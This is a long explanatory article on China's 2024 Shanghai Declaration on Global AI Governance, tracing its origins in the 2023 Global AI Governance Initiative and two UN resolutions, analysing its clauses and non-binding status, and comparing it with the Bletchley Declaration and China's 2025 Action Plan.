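# The 2024 Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance

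## From the 2023 Initiative to the Shanghai meeting of July 2024

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance is a non-binding statement on artificial intelligence that a Chinese-hosted conference issued in Shanghai on 4 July 2024. The English version, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), is about a thousand words long. Its five parts cover AI development, AI safety, a system of international governance with the United Nations as "main channel", public participation, and social well-being.

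Most of these ideas predated the meeting. China had set out many of them in October 2023 in a statement of principles called the Global AI Governance Initiative, and had won UN General Assembly approval for some of them three days before the declaration appeared.

### The World AI Conference

Shanghai has held the World AI Conference (WAIC) every year since 2018. Companies exhibit products there, and researchers, executives and officials give talks. According to *WORLD-CLASS PLATFORM FOR AI COOPERATION AND EXCHANGE* (Yuan, 2025), a promotional feature in the state newspaper China Daily, the first edition drew 72,000 guests from more than 40 countries. The 2019 edition became known abroad for a conversation between Jack Ma of Alibaba and Elon Musk of Tesla.

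The commercial side remained large in 2024. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024) reports over 300,000 visitors by the third afternoon, nearly double the previous year's attendance, with more than 500 companies and 1,500 exhibits. Participants agreed to deals worth more than 40 billion yuan, about $5.5 billion, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024).

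The diplomatic part of the event changed. The organisers renamed it the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and gave it the theme "Governing AI for Good and for All". The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024) lists nine co-hosts, including the Foreign Ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the city. Premier Li Qiang had already promoted the conference at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 and invited foreign experts to attend.

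Li then attended in person. The premier ranks second in the Chinese leadership, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that nobody of that rank had attended the conference before 2024. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation that runs its own forum at the event. The conference has since become more prominent. Xi Jinping gave a keynote address there in July 2026, which was the subject of DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists hosted at Stanford.

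Two days before the 2024 opening, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China wanted the new format to provide platforms for cooperation with "openness, inclusiveness, and equal participation" and to build consensus that respects differences between countries' policies (State Council of China, 2024). Both aims echo the 2023 Initiative.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, sent the full text to the Secretary-General. In his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), Zhang asked for the text to be circulated under five General Assembly agenda items, ranging from technology for sustainable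 development to the biological weapons convention. The UN issued it as document A/78/565 and circulated it to all member states without a vote, so it represents China's position, not the Assembly's.

Early in the text, China asks suppliers of AI products and services abroad to respect the receiving country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. It opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in another state's internal affairs or its "social systems and social order". The wording is broad enough for a government that controls political speech at home to cite it against an ordinary foreign chatbot as easily as against a foreign propaganda campaign.

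In the most pointed passage, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to keep other countries from developing AI. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. The passage names no country, but the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened those rules the day before Xi spoke. In the same part of the text, China says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it calls for AI technologies to be open to the public on open-source terms.

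The Initiative is more technical on safety. It proposes testing and assessing AI according to levels of risk, with "tiered and category-based management", meaning stricter handling of the kinds of system that could do more harm. It also calls on research and development organisations to make their systems more explainable and predictable, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Zhang's annex does not define control, give a procedure for checking it, or specify who would set the risk levels.

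The Initiative has one sentence on military use, which calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to take a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI. It does not rule out any weapon or practice. China also supports discussions within the UN framework about establishing an international institution to govern AI, but does not commit itself to any design, powers or date. The Initiative also asks for a greater voice for developing countries and for help in closing the gap between them and the leading AI powers.

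On the day of the speech, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson presented a shorter list of these points as the Initiative's "core components" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The list covers exclusive groups, risk-based testing, the UN institution and aid to developing countries. It omits the sentences on military use and human control, although it keeps the word "controllable".

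The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and can refer to accidents, misuse, cyberattack and threats against the state. The English version of the Initiative uses "security" and "secure" throughout. In the July 2024 declaration, the corresponding heading is "Maintaining AI safety", and "security" is mostly used for data and networks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) found the same change in the English version of a major Communist Party decision from later that month, which uses AI "safety" where some earlier documents used "security".

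The new translation is weak evidence of a turn towards the concerns of AI safety researchers, such as accidents and loss of control, because the Chinese word did not change. English usage was also still unsettled in July 2024. The Foreign Ministry's summary of Li's speech in Shanghai says in one paragraph that China attaches importance to the "security and governance" of AI, and in another that it wants AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The new translation does suggest that Chinese officials wanted to be understood in the international safety discussion, but readers have to infer what they meant by the word from the particular risks they listed.

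### Two General Assembly resolutions

Between the Initiative and the Shanghai meeting, the UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions devoted to AI, one led by the United States and the other by China.

The General Assembly adopted the US-led text without a vote on 21 March 2024, as Mishra (2024) reported for the UN's news service in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. When the United States tabled the draft ten days earlier, the 55 listed sponsors did not include China. By the day of adoption, the United States had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

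Much of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) concerns how governments should handle AI within their own countries. The Assembly encourages them to have systems tested for risks before deployment, to let users and third parties report flaws, misuse and incidents, and to support watermarks or labels on AI-generated content. It also calls on states to stop using systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. The resolution refers to human rights throughout, whereas the phrase does not appear in China's 2023 Initiative.

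China's resolution followed on 1 July 2024. Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang Jun as ambassador, introduced it. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reported that the Assembly adopted it unanimously with over 140 co-sponsors. According to Concordia AI, the United States was one of the co-sponsors. The resolution is about capacity building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

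The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) focuses on resources. The Assembly encourages richer states, and developing states that can afford it, to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres. It asks for more financing, training data in more languages, and a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". It also asks UN agencies to give tailored help within their existing mandates and resources, and the Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session on the difficulties developing countries face.

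The two resolutions overlap a good deal. The operative part of each begins by resolving to bridge digital divides between and within countries, and China's text adopts the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", along with references to human rights. Neither covers military AI. Both also refer to technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so a co-sponsor kept full control over what it exported. That probably made it easier for Washington and Beijing to support each other's drafts.

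China gave up some of its preferred wording to reach this consensus. The July resolution does not mention exclusive groups, technological monopolies or unilateral coercive measures, all prominent in the 2023 Initiative. Its closest language is the line about a non-discriminatory business environment. The resolution also gives the United Nations a narrower role, supporting a central and coordinating role for it in international *development cooperation*. The declaration issued three days later needed no other government's agreement, so China could ask for more, naming the UN as the main channel for AI governance as a whole.

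### The opening day in Shanghai

About 1,000 people attended the opening ceremony on 4 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) names three foreign guests: Luís Roberto Barroso, president of Brazil's Supreme Court; Dilma Rousseff, president of the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded; and Gerd Müller, head of the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). None of the three was a serving head of government. At the ceremony, UNIDO and China's industry ministry launched a Shanghai-based AI centre for manufacturing, intended mainly for developing countries.

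Li made three suggestions in his speech. He asked countries to support innovation by doing joint research, letting data flow across borders, trading freely in equipment and keeping supply chains stable. He proposed spreading the benefits more widely by helping developing countries with networks, computing power and data, and by providing cheap AI services to small firms and the general public. On governance, he wanted countries to coordinate their rules and technical standards and to set up "an international mechanism with universal participation".

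The calls for free trade in equipment and stable supply chains restate the Initiative's complaint about coercive measures in positive terms. Both had practical importance for China, which was under chip controls. Concordia AI reported that when China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation a year after the speech, official media listed nearly the same three headings as the organisation's goals.

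China also held a ministerial roundtable with more than 30 countries, the first such meeting at the conference. According to Concordia AI's review of 2024, the ministers discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety, or limits that should hold regardless of countries' other disagreements. The review does not report that they agreed on a list of limits.

The programme gave more space to safety than in 2023. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance out of 107 in 2024, up from 10 out of 133 in 2023. The share rose from about 7.5 to 14 per cent, partly because the total number of forums fell. Concordia AI ran one of the 15 itself, and its category combines safety with governance in general. The three main forums covered global AI governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers, so none was yet devoted to safety alone.

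At Concordia AI's forum on 5 July, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio presented the interim findings of an international scientific report on AI safety (Concordia AI, 2024). Panellists agreed that existing alignment methods, which aim to make a model behave as its developers intend, could not ensure safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, suggested that one-tenth of AI research and development should go to safety, and the Shanghai law professor Ji Weidong supported one-third.

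Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor on the UN's advisory body on AI, criticised governance based on risk levels and described China's approach as based on values, although the Chinese government's Initiative had proposed a system of risk levels.

### Who announced the declaration

The conference issued the declaration at the same ceremony. Li gave the main speech, but the official record does not show that he presented the declaration. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported only that the conference had issued it, and listed Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, among those who attended.

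Other accounts are more specific. Concordia AI staff who were in the hall reported that Li gave opening remarks and Chen announced the declaration. Zhu's *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (2024), on the Shanghai news site SHINE, also names Chen, as does China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024), which the city government republished on its website. These three accounts agree and none names anyone else, so it was Chen who announced the declaration. His reported appeal for "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry follows the declaration's closing paragraph almost word for word.

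As Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen outranked the city's mayor, and he also sat on the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership body. Zhu described the declaration as representing China's stance on AI, but the host city's leader released it, while the premier spoke for the national government.

China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) describes the event as "adopting" the declaration, which normally implies a decision by the participants, but none of the accounts of the ceremony mentions a vote or a signing.

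## What the declaration says and whom it binds

The English text has 19 paragraphs under five headings, plus a short opening and closing. Seven paragraphs are about development and five are about safety. All 19 begin with "we", but nothing in the text indicates who "we" are.

### Development

In the first part, the drafters promise joint research on AI for fields such as health care, farming and transport, and say they will monitor and reduce AI's effects on employment. In the more contentious clauses, which are about access to the technology, they undertake to "promote fair distribution of AI infrastructure" and to "avoid technical barriers".

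AI infrastructure usually means data centres, the specialised chips inside them, and the electricity and networks they need. A few countries, led by the United States and China, have most of it. The declaration does not define fair distribution, which could mean subsidised computing power for poor countries or simply an equal right to buy chips.

"Technical barriers" is just as open to interpretation. In trade law the phrase refers to product standards and certification rules that make importing harder, but Chinese state media gave it a broader meaning. In a commentary for the news agency Xinhua, *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* ("Towards a better intelligent future together"), Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) quoted the clause soon after condemning technological monopolies, unilateral sanctions and the "small yard, high fence", Washington's own term for its strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. The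 declaration does not mention chips, sanctions or export controls, so a government that restricts chip exports could still say it agrees with the whole text.

The Shanghai Declaration supports a "free and orderly flow" of data in accordance with the law. The qualification matters because many countries restrict data transfers abroad, and China requires security reviews for some transfers. The declaration also opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training", which may refer to biased training data or to datasets that their owners keep from others.

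The part ends with the rights of states. It says all countries should have "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" in developing and using AI, and each should write its own AI laws to suit its national conditions. Anyone supplying AI abroad should follow the receiving country's laws and respect its social system, religious and cultural traditions and values. TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024) presented this as a demand on companies. The principle would apply both to Chinese chatbots in the European Union and to foreign ones in China.

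### Safety

The safety section starts with privacy and the compatibility of different countries' data protection rules. It then covers AI that can be "reviewed, monitored and traced", the phrase that opens TechNode's report. In practice this would probably mean that outsiders could inspect a system, someone could watch it while it runs, and records would link a harmful output to the system and company behind it. The declaration sets no technical standard for any of these.

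The declaration also repeats the 2023 Initiative's call for testing by risk level. Countries are to do this "in light of their national conditions", so each can set its own levels. For industry, the declaration favours "self-discipline norms", or voluntary codes, which companies can revise faster than legislatures can change laws.

Most of the remaining safety clauses are about deliberate misuse. They cover hacking, malware, the theft of personal information, and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. Concordia AI mentioned only hacking and terrorism in its one-line summary of the declaration.

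The declaration also includes a decision to "jointly combat" the use of AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation, while respecting "international and domestic legal frameworks". A government could use the reference to domestic law to treat truthful criticism as disinformation. Its critics could cite the reference to international law in reply, since most states have accepted treaty obligations on free expression. The clause itself contains no protection for speech.

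### Governance, the public and social well-being

Commentators quote the third part of the Shanghai Declaration most often. It advocates a global mechanism for governing AI and says that its signatories "support the role of the United Nations as the main channel". It does not specify which UN body this means, or whether the UN should write rules or only host discussions. The word "main" leaves room for other channels, such as summits and technical standards bodies. The declaration also calls for more "representation and voice" for developing countries, but does not mention seats or votes.

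The same part of the declaration includes a less prominent agreement to share policies and practices for testing, certifying and regulating AI with international organisations and professional institutes. This may be easier to act on, because regulators could begin such exchanges without a new treaty or institution.

The last two parts have only two paragraphs each. The fourth is about including the public in decisions on AI, through consultations and surveys, and about teaching people how AI works and what its dangers are. The fifth lists beneficial uses, including energy management, biodiversity, education and care for the elderly.

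### Who "we" are

Contemporary accounts differ on who issued the declaration. China Daily wrote that the city of Shanghai released it. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) and *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), a briefing from the National University of Singapore, treated it as a statement by China. The UN agency UNIDO (2024), whose director-general spoke at the ceremony, reported the release but did not say that it had endorsed the text.

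These accounts are compatible because a Chinese city could issue a statement of national policy at a conference that national ministries co-hosted. But they do not show that any other government agreed to it. There appears to be no public list of signatories, no named drafter and no record of a government formally endorsing the text later.

Xinhua reported that attendees from across the world "widely endorsed" China's proposal for AI governance, but none of the foreign attendees it quoted commented on the declaration. Sassine Ghazi, head of the American chip-design software company Synopsys, spoke in favour of global cooperation, and Brazil's deputy consul-general in Shanghai spoke about the gap between rich and developing countries. Yao Xu of Fudan University said in Huanqiu's *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024) ("China contributes wisdom to global AI governance") that the declaration had received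 positive responses from all sides, but did not name any. The 143 states mentioned in the same article co-sponsored China's UN resolution, a separate text.

The declaration places no legal duty on anyone, including China. It is not a treaty, which would need the consent of at least two states or other parties able to make one. A state can sometimes bind itself by a unilateral statement, but only if someone with authority to commit the state makes it in clear, specific terms. Shanghai's Party secretary would not normally have that authority, and the declaration's clauses are too general anyway.

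The declaration is non-binding, and it has no deadlines, budget, monitoring procedure or implementing body that would help put it into practice. Its closing paragraph only appeals for "positive responses". The nearest thing to a follow-up is *Emerging Trends in Global AI Governance Bilingual Edition* (2025), from the Center for Global AI Innovation and Governance, in which a Fudan University team that included Yao used the declaration as the starting point for a survey of the field. The team interviewed experts from more than ten countries and concluded that AI's technical and security risks "remain inadequately addressed".

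### Three clauses in practice

The problem becomes clearer if one tries to apply particular clauses.

In the declaration's clause on fair distribution of infrastructure, the only actor is "we" and the only duty is to "promote" a fair distribution. The clause gives no starting figures, target or date. If a low-income country still had no large data centre five years after the declaration, its government would have nobody to complain to and could not show that anyone had fallen short. A chip-exporting state could say that it had done its part by selling to all buyers at the market price, and a donor that had paid for a single training course could make much the same argument.

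The clause on risk-based testing is more concrete. It applies to each national government, and an outside observer could check whether a country has a testing system with risk levels. But the drafters only "encourage" countries to build one, so a government that never does has not broken a promise. The declaration also has no common scale, so two governments could follow the advice and still place the same model at different levels.

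The United Nations clause says to "support" the UN's role as the main channel. Voting for a UN resolution on AI would presumably count. A breach is harder to identify, because a government could put most of its effort into summits outside the UN and still maintain that it regards the UN as the main channel. To make clear what counts as a breach, the declaration would have had to list the decisions that belong to the UN, such as setting safety standards or investigating serious accidents.

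### Comparison with the 2023 Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

Two earlier texts help show which of these features were choices. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, came out of a November 2023 summit near London that China attended.

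| | 2023 Initiative | Bletchley Declaration | Shanghai Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parties | China | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | None |
| Human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Unintended issues of control" among the risks | Human supervision where AI helps to manage AI risks |
| Most capable models | No special rule | "Particularly strong responsibility" for developers | No special rule |
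| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Concern about risks in biotechnology | Not mentioned |
| Military AI | "Prudent and responsible attitude" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Trade restrictions | Opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" | Not mentioned | "Avoid technical barriers" |
| International body | UN talks on a new institution | Existing forums and future summits | UN as "main channel" |

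Like the Shanghai Declaration, the Bletchley Declaration is non-binding, but it has the advantage that anyone can see which governments accepted it. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the attending countries agreed to the text. The participants also said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, a modest commitment that outsiders could check, and they met in Seoul that May.

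On risks, the Bletchley Declaration focuses mainly on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. The participating governments, including China, wrote that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and called on developers of unusually powerful systems to test them for safety. The Shanghai Declaration, issued eight months later, includes neither the category nor the warning. It keeps "controllability" as a general aim but does not discuss loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system.

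Chinese officials and scientists were aware of that risk. Premier Li had called human control of AI a red line at Davos in January 2024, according to Concordia AI. At the Shanghai conference, science minister Yin Hejun described constant human oversight as a point of consensus, Xinhua reported. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, raised loss of control at Concordia AI's forum the next day. A Shanghai government official cited the Bletchley Declaration in his opening remarks there.

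Zhou also told the conference that only 1 per cent of investment went to AI security or to work that put safety first, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's website. The declaration sets no spending target.

The omission of military AI has a more reasonable explanation. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, treats the declaration as part of a set of documents that includes separate Chinese position papers on military applications and on ethics. Cai, a professor at Fudan, argues that together they give a coherent account. The position papers are less help in deciding how to handle the most capable general-purpose models, since China issued both before ChatGPT appeared.

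The declaration covers more everyday economic and social matters than the 2023 Initiative, including jobs, hacking, digital literacy, public consultation, care for the elderly and the use of AI in mining and logistics. The fair distribution of infrastructure is also new, at least in those words. Much of the safety language was already in the Initiative, including the clause on terrorists and the wording about review, monitoring and tracing.

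The declaration softens or drops several of China's sharper positions. It reduces the 2023 Initiative's passage against ideological lines, exclusive groups and supply-chain disruption to two words about technical barriers, and replaces the call for open-source AI with a "spirit of openness and shared benefit". It omits the word "sovereignty" and the objection to interference in other states' internal affairs, but keeps the underlying demand to obey local law. It also omits the Initiative's requests for more explainable and predictable AI and its warning against bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. Neither the declaration nor the Initiative mentions human rights, although China's UN resolution does.

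Nobody involved has publicly explained these changes. A likely reason is that the hosts were issuing the text in front of foreign executives and UN officials, and milder wording carried less risk of embarrassment.

### Reception in 2024

Chinese commentators presented the declaration as the next stage of the 2023 Initiative. Cai wrote that it was meant to "extend and implement" the Initiative's principles. The American law firm Akin similarly called the declaration a "further refinement and implementation" in *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai*. People's Daily (2024), the Communist Party's newspaper, described the whole conference as a step in implementing Xi's proposal.

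"Extend" is a fair description, given the new social and economic material. "Implement" is harder to defend, because an implementing document would normally assign tasks to someone. Cai credits the declaration with "concrete strategies" but concedes that China's proposals face early difficulties in implementation, and blames a lack of platforms and ideological bias.

The first complaint outside China was that the declaration was vague. In *China's ambitions for global AI governance*, Oxford researcher Roberts (2024) wrote that it carries little significance when read in isolation. A writer for the technology magazine New Atlas wondered whether its guidelines would lead to cooperation or protect the public. Defenders can answer that international texts often begin with broad principles and that details come later, and China did publish a 13-point Action Plan the following July. Roberts partly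 accepts this defense and advises reading the declaration as part of a wider Chinese effort.

Roberts is more critical of the effort itself. He says China was reacting from a weak position because Western states had led most of the earlier work on AI principles, sometimes intending to exclude China, and ChatGPT then surprised Chinese policymakers just as world leaders took up the subject. He argues that China talks about inclusion while mostly building partnerships against Western dominance, through the BRICS group and the G77 bloc of developing countries. He also points to China's refusal to sign an agreement at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

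Cai replies that the declaration does not limit cooperation to "membership" and encourages broad participation. The wording supports this, but the declaration gives others nothing to join, so the invitation commits China to little. China's conduct at Bletchley is better evidence against Roberts, because there it accepted, alongside the United States, a text written under British leadership. One refusal six months later does not show that China avoids every forum it does not lead, and Roberts says only that the refusal "could be interpreted" as reticence.

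The two also disagree about the United Nations. Roberts considers it unsuitable for many urgent AI problems because the technology is complex and the organisation is gridlocked. Cai believes that only a body with near-universal membership can bring competing national approaches together. Both arguments have some merit. Small groups of capable states can agree on technical tests more quickly, but countries outside the group have little reason to accept the results. The declaration is compatible with dividing the work between the UN and smaller groups, but it does not propose this.

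A 2024 analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, interpreted the 2023 Initiative as an attempt to delegitimise American chip controls and present China as a development partner for the Global South. This is only indirect evidence about the declaration, because its drafters removed the passage that the analysis quoted. The complaint in that passage did reappear in speeches and commentary around the declaration. Xinhua reported that vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu opposed monopolies on AI resources and "exclusionary alliances" at the conference's main governance forum.

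China's argument about unequal access can be right even though China stands to gain from ending the controls. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the strongest version of the argument in the Huanqiu article, saying that safety is only part of AI governance and does not belong to a club of developed countries. She said most developing countries had yet to benefit from AI. Roberts also called the focus on partnerships "understandable" given the geopolitics. China's case was weak in practice because the declaration did not commit China to supply any computing power, money or training of its own.

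## The 2025 Action Plan and what it added

China began with the declaration's development aims. In September 2024 it announced a programme of training and technical help for developing countries, and in December it launched a group of states at the United Nations to support the work. A broader 13-point Action Plan followed at the next Shanghai conference, in July 2025.

### The capacity-building plan

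Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at UN headquarters in New York on 25 September 2024 (Xinhua, *Chinese foreign minister*, 2024). In the published text of his speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024), Wang presented the plan as a way to implement China's General Assembly resolution of July 2024. He did not mention the Shanghai Declaration but used its phrase "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules".

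The plan has five goals: infrastructure, industrial applications, education and training, data, and safety. Under these, China lists ten actions of its own. In nine of them, China says it "is ready to" do something, such as build joint laboratories, develop AI models for farming and health care, or help create data in more languages. Only one action has a number and a deadline, with China promising ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Neither the 2023 Initiative nor the declaration contains a promise as easy to check. The law scholar Backer (2025) reproduces the plan's full text in *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)*.

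China had already held its first AI capacity-building workshop in Shanghai with the UN Secretariat, which drew participants from nearly 40 countries. The third opened at East China Normal University in October 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025) calls the workshop a concrete step in implementing the plan. The six-day programme included visits to robotics centres, universities and medical institutions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). Ahmed Saleh, an Egyptian foreign ministry official who took part, called the pace of three workshops in 15 months "remarkably fast".

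Three is still well short of the promised ten. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, gave the same figure in May 2026, after the deadline, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*. But the promise also covered seminars, and other parts of the Chinese government run their own courses. The science ministry hosted one in Shanghai in April 2026 for 21 people from 12 developing countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). China may have reached ten by counting smaller events like this one, but there appears to be no public list to check against.

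The plan goes further on safety than the declaration, which left testing to each country. In it, China supports "global, interoperable" frameworks for assessing AI risks under the UN, and joint risk assessments of AI research and applications. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* singled out both proposals. China is more cautious in the list of its own actions, where it offers to share policies and testing practices and to "jointly address" risks, but does not specify who would carry out a joint assessment or on which systems.

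### The Group of Friends

Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal circle of states interested in a subject, with no binding powers. The group first met on 3 December 2024, with China and Zambia as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024). China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reports that more than 80 other countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Russia, sent representatives.

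Unlike the declaration, the group gave other governments something to take part in. The attendance figure is weaker evidence of support, since a diplomat can attend an opening meeting without backing the programme. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI found few public details of the group's plans.

By May 2026 it had held four open meetings, which together with the three workshops had drawn nearly 200 representatives. Fu said that regional workshops in Africa and the Asia-Pacific would follow, run with the UN's economic and social department. Workshops for officials do little to close gaps in computing power, data and financing. At the same meeting, Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, warned that these gaps could widen the divide between rich and poor economies.

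### Li Qiang's 2025 speech

Premier Li Qiang opened the Shanghai conference again on 26 July 2025. As in 2024, he made three suggestions: spreading the benefits of existing AI more widely, cooperating on new breakthroughs, and governing the technology jointly. Concordia AI, whose staff attended the speech, judged his main messages very similar to those of 2024.

Li was somewhat more specific about risks. He mentioned machine hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and AI proliferation, according to China Daily (2025). He said humans should always control AI. Reuters (2025) reported that he criticised governance as fragmented and called for a globally recognised framework. He also proposed the body that later became the World AI Cooperation Organization. The government published only a summary of the speech, so he may have said more about safety than the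 public record shows.

Li described AI as an international public good, meaning roughly something that should benefit every country. The Action Plan repeats the idea, but the official English version says that AI *is* an international public good, while the Chinese says that it *can be* one. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates the Chinese phrase as "potential". The Chinese wording is more accurate, since private companies own most of the leading models and charge for using them.

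### The thirteen points

The conference issued the Action Plan on the day of Li's speech. *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. Like Wang's plan, it does not mention the Shanghai Declaration.

Nine of the 13 points are mainly about development. They call for faster construction of clean power, networks, computing capacity and data centres, the use of AI in industries from farming to retail, and cross-border open-source communities. The plan also calls on governments to lead by using reliable AI in health care, education and transport, and to assess the safety of those systems regularly. One point encourages the leading AI countries to help developing ones through joint laboratories, training and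 shared datasets.

The Action Plan also addresses the resources AI consumes, proposing joint standards for energy and water efficiency and wider use of low-power chips. The declaration had treated energy management only as something AI could improve.

Some of the plan's open-source language restores content that the declaration had dropped from the 2023 Initiative. The plan calls for shared technical documentation, compatible products and the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". It does not specify who decides what is sensitive, which allows for both American chip controls and China's own export restrictions.

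The tenth point is the only one wholly about safety. It covers risk assessment, testing, emergency response, the security of training data, and records that make AI services traceable. It also calls for more research spending and for systems that are easier to interpret, another of the Initiative's proposals that the declaration had left out. Other safety measures appear elsewhere in the plan. The open-source point includes technical safety guidelines for developers, and the capacity-building point includes platforms for "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, so that one country could accept another's test results without repeating the tests. Concordia AI read these measures as a sign of growing support for building safety into open-source and aid projects.

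The remaining three points concern governance. They support the UN as the main channel, call for technical standards on safety, industry and ethics, and encourage companies and think tanks from different countries to keep talking to each other.

The plan has no special rule for the most capable models and does not mention loss of control, weapons of mass destruction or military AI. Speakers at the same conference raised some of these subjects. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what humans can predict or control. At the conference's first plenary devoted to AI safety, Yu Xiaohui, head of a government-backed technology think tank, discussed the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A year after the declaration, experts were still raising risks that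 the official text left out, although they now had a more prominent place at the conference.

### Comparison with the declaration

| Subject | Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | "Fair distribution" | Power, networks, data centres and common computing standards, with support for the Global South | Sharpens |
| Data | Lawful, free and orderly flow; joint datasets | The same, plus study of a global data-sharing platform | Mostly repeats |
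| Open source | General "spirit of openness" | Cross-border communities, compliance rules and safety guidelines | Adds |
| Testing | National systems based on risk levels | Tiered testing, plus mutual recognition of safety assessments | Sharpens |
| Emergency response | Not mentioned | Development of emergency response to AI risks and threats | Adds |
| Sharing of threat information | Not mentioned | Countries to promote it | Adds |
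| Standards bodies | None named | International Telecommunication Union, International Organization for Standardization and International Electrotechnical Commission | Sharpens |
| UN mechanisms | UN as "main channel" | The same, plus support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Sharpens |

The data-sharing platform was not new in July 2025, because Wang's capacity-building plan had already suggested exploring one.

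The entry on threat information depends partly on translation. The official English version refers to sharing "information" and responding to "AI safety risks and threats", while the Chinese text refers directly to sharing threat information, which is how both Geopolitechs and Concordia AI translate it. Governments could satisfy the English wording by exchanging general reports, but threat information normally means details of particular attacks, flaws or dangerous behaviour that others can act on quickly. States may be reluctant to give such details to a rival, and the plan does not specify what they should share, with whom, or how to keep it confidential.

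Emergency response and threat sharing are the most useful additions for safety. The declaration concentrated on preventing harm and included little about what countries should do after something goes wrong.

The Action Plan also has no counterpart to the declaration's clauses on disinformation, terrorism, employment, care for the elderly or public consultation. It drops the phrase "fair distribution" of infrastructure, and with it the suggestion that countries might have some claim to a share. Its guiding principles bring back "sovereignty", a word the declaration had avoided. The plan is more detailed than the declaration on technology and infrastructure, but does not replace it on social questions.

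### From principles to action

Yao Xu's team at Fudan argues in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026) that since the Action Plan, AI governance has moved from principles towards mechanisms, training and projects. The conference organisers launched the team's research centre at the same ceremony as the plan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). The team's report describes Chinese projects in detail but is sympathetic to them.

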